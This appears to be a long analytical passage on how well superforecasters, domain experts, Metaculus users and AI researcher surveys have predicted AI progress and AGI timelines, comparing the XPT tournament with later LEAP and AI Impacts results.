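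The experts' lead in AI is also less impressive given the climate questions, where their forecasts for two technologies were further off than the superforecasters'. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists in a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, and in AI they happened to be right. That would explain both the AI and climate results, though two climate technologies are too few to establish it.

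Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The difference between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

The trend formula and the no-change formula both did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The trend formula's success is therefore weak support for the forecasters who extended recent AI trends. But assuming no change would have been a terrible forecast on the AI benchmarks.

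FRI had also hoped to learn whose long-run views deserved more trust. It found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run risks.

### Forecasts made since 2025

The XPT forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT came out, which might explain the superforecasters' misses. Todd's review helps test that explanation because it covers forecasts from the last 18 months. He scores a different group of superforecasters, who appear to come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that FRI began in 2025 and that Todd joined that August.

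Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters thought it would take until the end of 2026 for AI to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours, but AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed that by July.

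The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

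Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The lack of such an effect is consistent with the XPT superforecasters' belief that AI would pass tests long before it transformed world output.

Even on benchmarks, some forecasters foresaw how fast AI would improve. Epoch AI scored the forecasts from a survey about where AI would be at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right, and the median was also very close on a test of AI research tasks. On a cybersecurity test, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. By contrast, Todd predicted in August 2025 that FrontierMath scores would be 32% at the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel.

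### Where the two questions stand

AI has very probably met two of the four criteria for advanced AI by December 2026. Since 2024, leading models have scored above 90% on MMLU, the exam Metaculus uses to judge the question-answering criterion. On the programming criterion, Todd reports that AI solved 53% of LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025. That test uses competition problems, the hardest of which are well beyond the job-interview level the XPT question asked for.

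It is less clear whether the other two criteria have been met. Most public Turing tests have been short chats, and nobody appears to have published a two-hour adversarial test that a machine reliably passed. Specialised programs mastered *Montezuma's Revenge* years ago, but with far more than 100 hours of practice, and no developer appears to have shown a general-purpose model learning it within that limit. Today's best models might pass both tests if someone ran them. If so, the question is still open largely because nobody has, as one team foresaw in 2022.

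Nick Bostrom doesn't appear to have said that AGI exists, though he has come close. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that in September 2025 he thought the world was "on the track towards" it. Early in 2026, he described the AI systems that come before superintelligence as "roughly human-level" (Gulan Media, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, 2026). As of July, he still treated AGI's arrival date as uncertain, according to Shortform's summary of his appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, *#2525* (2026). In September, the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy reported his view that some AI agents behave as if they were self-aware and sometimes discuss moral philosophy better than many philosophers (*ఏఐ ఇప్పటికే మనుషుల్లా ఆలోచిస్తోంది*, 2026).

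Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, goes further in Achiam and Jaffee (2026), *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*, suggesting that society may already have entered the AGI era without fully noticing. But the XPT question depends on Bostrom's opinion, and he could easily require a system that does messy work as well as people do. Even so, the superforecasters' 1% for 2030 now looks much too low, because Bostrom already uses words like "roughly human-level" and AI has at least three more years to meet his standard.

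## How the dates compare with Metaculus and expert surveys

When the XPT closed in October 2022, both superforecasters and experts gave later dates for advanced AI than Metaculus users did. The XPT's advanced AI question shares criteria with two AGI questions that Metaculus opened in 2020. The easier is *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), and the harder is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

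| | Easier Metaculus question | XPT advanced AI | Harder Metaculus question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing test of the Loebner Silver Prize type | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas, 75th percentile on SAT maths | High competency across diverse fields | 75% in every MMLU subject, 90% on average |
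| Programming | None | High competency on APPS | 90% on APPS |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Within 100 hours of play | Within 100 hours of play | None |
| Robotics | None | None | Assemble a complex model car |

The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots that tried to pass as human. Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. Hadshar judges the XPT question to be harder than the first Metaculus question and easier than the second. That seems right overall, though a system could meet the second question's criteria without playing *Montezuma's Revenge*.

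On 31 October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one, which also requires the system to build a model car. If Hadshar is right that the XPT's question falls between these two in difficulty, Metaculus users would have put the XPT's advanced AI between those years. The XPT experts predicted 2046 and the superforecasters 2060, both later than the Metaculus median for the harder question.

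The rules for settling the questions may explain a little of the gap. Metaculus accepts a credible statement from developers that an existing system could meet the criteria, while the XPT question required somebody to have tested the system. But this difference seems unlikely to account for twenty years.

Selection could explain more of the difference. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and a commenter on a post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal says the site is heavily used by effective altruists and readers of LessWrong, a forum where belief in near-term AGI is strong.

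Still, some forecasters with very good records also gave early dates. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small group known for its results in forecasting competitions, gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who had access to experts. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures crosses 50% in about 2042.

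The XPT superforecasters' probabilities that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI were 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%. They and Samotsvety were only about six points apart for 2100, and disagreed mostly about when in the century AGI would come. Samotsvety had the advantage of forecasting after ChatGPT's release, and its test may be easier to pass than convincing Bostrom. Those two differences probably do not explain all of the gap between 1% and 31%.

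### Metaculus since 2022

The medians below come from The Decoder for 2020 and 2023, from Hadshar for 2022, and from Metaculus itself for later dates.

| Date of forecast | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
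| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median for the easier question changed most before the XPT closed, falling by more than twenty years between early 2020 and October 2022. However, the question was new in early 2020 and probably had few forecasters.

Since 2023 the median for the easier question has mostly moved later, even as AI improved very quickly. The question's wording probably explains much of this. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which is a hard condition to meet for a model trained on much of the internet. Somebody also has to run the tests, or a developer has to say confidently that its system would pass. The date that counts is when the developers first described the system in public, even if judges accept it only later.

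The harder question is more informative about ability, but its median is unstable. It moved three years later between February and October 2025, then moved most of the way back. The date by which Metaculus users gave a 75% chance of general AI changed more, from June 2045 in the October 2025 forecast to October 2036 in the second half of 2026. The XPT superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of advanced AI by 2035, on criteria that Hadshar considers easier. The 2026 Metaculus forecast reflects four more years of news, so the comparison doesn't show how much the two groups would disagree today.

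### Surveys of AI researchers

Metaculus users and XPT participants are both unusual groups, so AI researchers' views are a useful comparison. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

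For years, surveys like these gave similar dates. Hadshar lists three from 2017 to 2019, with medians of 2060, 2061 and 2068 for human-level machine intelligence. The 2022 survey gave 2060, or 2059 in AI Impacts' first summary. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 2047 from the October 2023 survey. The researchers' median had moved 13 years earlier in about a year, a shift almost as large as the gap between the XPT's two groups.

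The 2047 date is for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| 2023 survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
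| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The researchers put the date for occupations 69 years after the date for tasks, though it should be no later. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do the surgeon's job. Slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain the gap, since both questions asked what would be feasible.

Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But both groups came from the same population of researchers, so a difference this large almost certainly comes from the wording. Perhaps people asked about occupations picture a particular nurse or teacher, while people asked about tasks picture something more like a benchmark.

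Surveying thousands of researchers makes it less likely that a few odd answers will move the median, which was a serious worry with the XPT's nine AI domain experts. But a larger sample doesn't show which wording captures what researchers believe.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the two sets of answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, so the analysis involves fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. Both steps require judgement. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and Adamczewski warns against quoting a single median year. Researchers' answers to the tasks question alone give a 50% chance by 2047, compared with about 20% by then in the combined forecast.

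*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year difference but gives the wrong definition of high-level machine intelligence. Its definition, the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and is much easier to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply. The review also notes that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

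Comparing the researchers' dates with the XPT's is risky because the questions differed. The XPT experts gave 2046 and researchers in the 2023 survey gave 2047, but the survey question described a far more capable machine. A researcher who expected machines to do every task by 2047 would presumably expect one to pass the XPT's four tests well before then. Survey respondents also had to assume that science would continue without disruption, while XPT forecasters had to allow for wars and other catastrophes.

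The XPT's postmortem survey offers a closer match, because its question was about AI cheap enough to substitute fully for human labour. The medians for 2070 were 13% among superforecasters and 25% among all experts, both far below the researchers' 50% by 2047 for every task. A straight line between the researchers' two figures for occupations gives about 27% by 2070, close to the XPT experts' answer. The superforecasters were therefore more sceptical than the researchers on either wording, but the gap is much larger when the researchers' question is about tasks.

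The framing effect is less of a problem when comparing the two groups within the XPT. Superforecasters and experts answered the same question, so different wording can't explain why superforecasters said 2060 and experts said 2046, although the groups may have interpreted the question differently.

AI Impacts described the results of its 2024 survey as "sooner than we thought", but even these respondents were much too cautious about mathematics. Their date for solving a famous open problem was 2054.

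### The 2026 expert panel

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's current series of surveys, gives the most direct recent comparison between superforecasters and experts. Both groups answered its questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

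LEAP's definition of AGI is harder to meet than the XPT's four tests in most ways, but it leaves out physical work, which the AI Impacts questions include. It is also more lenient about cost than the AI Impacts questions. A system that did an accountant's work at three times an accountant's wage could count as AGI for LEAP, but it would fail AI Impacts' requirement that machines be cheaper than people.

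The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters' date was three years earlier than the experts', whereas in the XPT it had been 14 years later.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than an unconditional median would be. The experts' conditional forecast was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each probability by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives 20%, 40% and 60%. Linear interpolation between the last two puts the unconditional median at about 2057 or 2058. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047. These figures are approximate because the group medians may come from different people.

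FRI asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that a system met the definition of AGI. As with the Bostrom question, forecasters must predict how the judges will vote as well as how the technology will develop. The panel would also have to exist in 2050, but FRI planned to run LEAP only through 2028.

In 2025, titotal criticised an earlier LEAP question of this kind. FRI had described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid" progress, which FRI's report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A share of votes is not a probability, because someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and also certain that those panellists would be wrong.

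Even asking for the probability of a majority vote, as the AGI question does, would not reveal exactly what forecasters believe. In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects the panel to vote for "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance of a "rapid" vote is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

For likely events, the panel's errors have the opposite effect and lower the forecasts. With the same error rates, a forecaster who was 90% sure of AGI would give an 83% chance that the panel would recognise it. So the 80% figures may slightly understate how likely LEAP's forecasters think AGI is, and the dates may include some years between AGI's arrival and the panel's agreement that it has arrived.

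FRI corrected its report after the criticism. Karger defended questions about the panel, arguing that FRI can score them later and that a panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than one stubborn expert's. These are good reasons to ask such questions, but the answers would be much easier to interpret if FRI also asked people directly for their own probability, as titotal proposed.

The LEAP forecasts may also be out of date. The survey closed four months before OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of its authors expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They have long expected faster AI progress than most forecasters do, and automating AI research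 is a narrower goal than LEAP's AGI, so their date isn't a substitute for LEAP's. But even the most optimistic of them had previously given such a system only even odds of arriving before 2029.

### Whether the superforecasters changed their minds

Within LEAP, the gap between superforecasters' and experts' median dates for AGI is small. Both groups gave AGI the same 80% chance, so the conditional form of the question doesn't obscure a large disagreement. This doesn't necessarily mean that superforecasters have moved toward the experts' view.

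LEAP has its own panel, so the difference between its 2047 date and the XPT's 2060 doesn't show that the XPT's forecasters changed their minds. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists, whereas the XPT recruited specialists in catastrophic risks. The two also define AGI differently, and the XPT's dates weren't conditional on AI arriving this century.

Comparing the XPT and LEAP dates directly can be misleading. The experts' date moved from 2046 in the XPT to 2050 in LEAP, or to about 2057 without the condition, even though AI beat most forecasts during the four years between them. The later dates are far more likely to result from FRI asking different experts about a more demanding kind of AI than from experts becoming more sceptical. The same changes could have moved the superforecasters' date in either direction.

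Another LEAP question gives better evidence of changed minds, because FRI put it to the same people twice, nine months apart. Respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them roughly halved. These superforecasters may not have taken part in the XPT, and the question was about AI's impact rather than its arrival. Still, they moved towards the experts in nine months, which the XPT's superforecasters had not done in months of paid debate.
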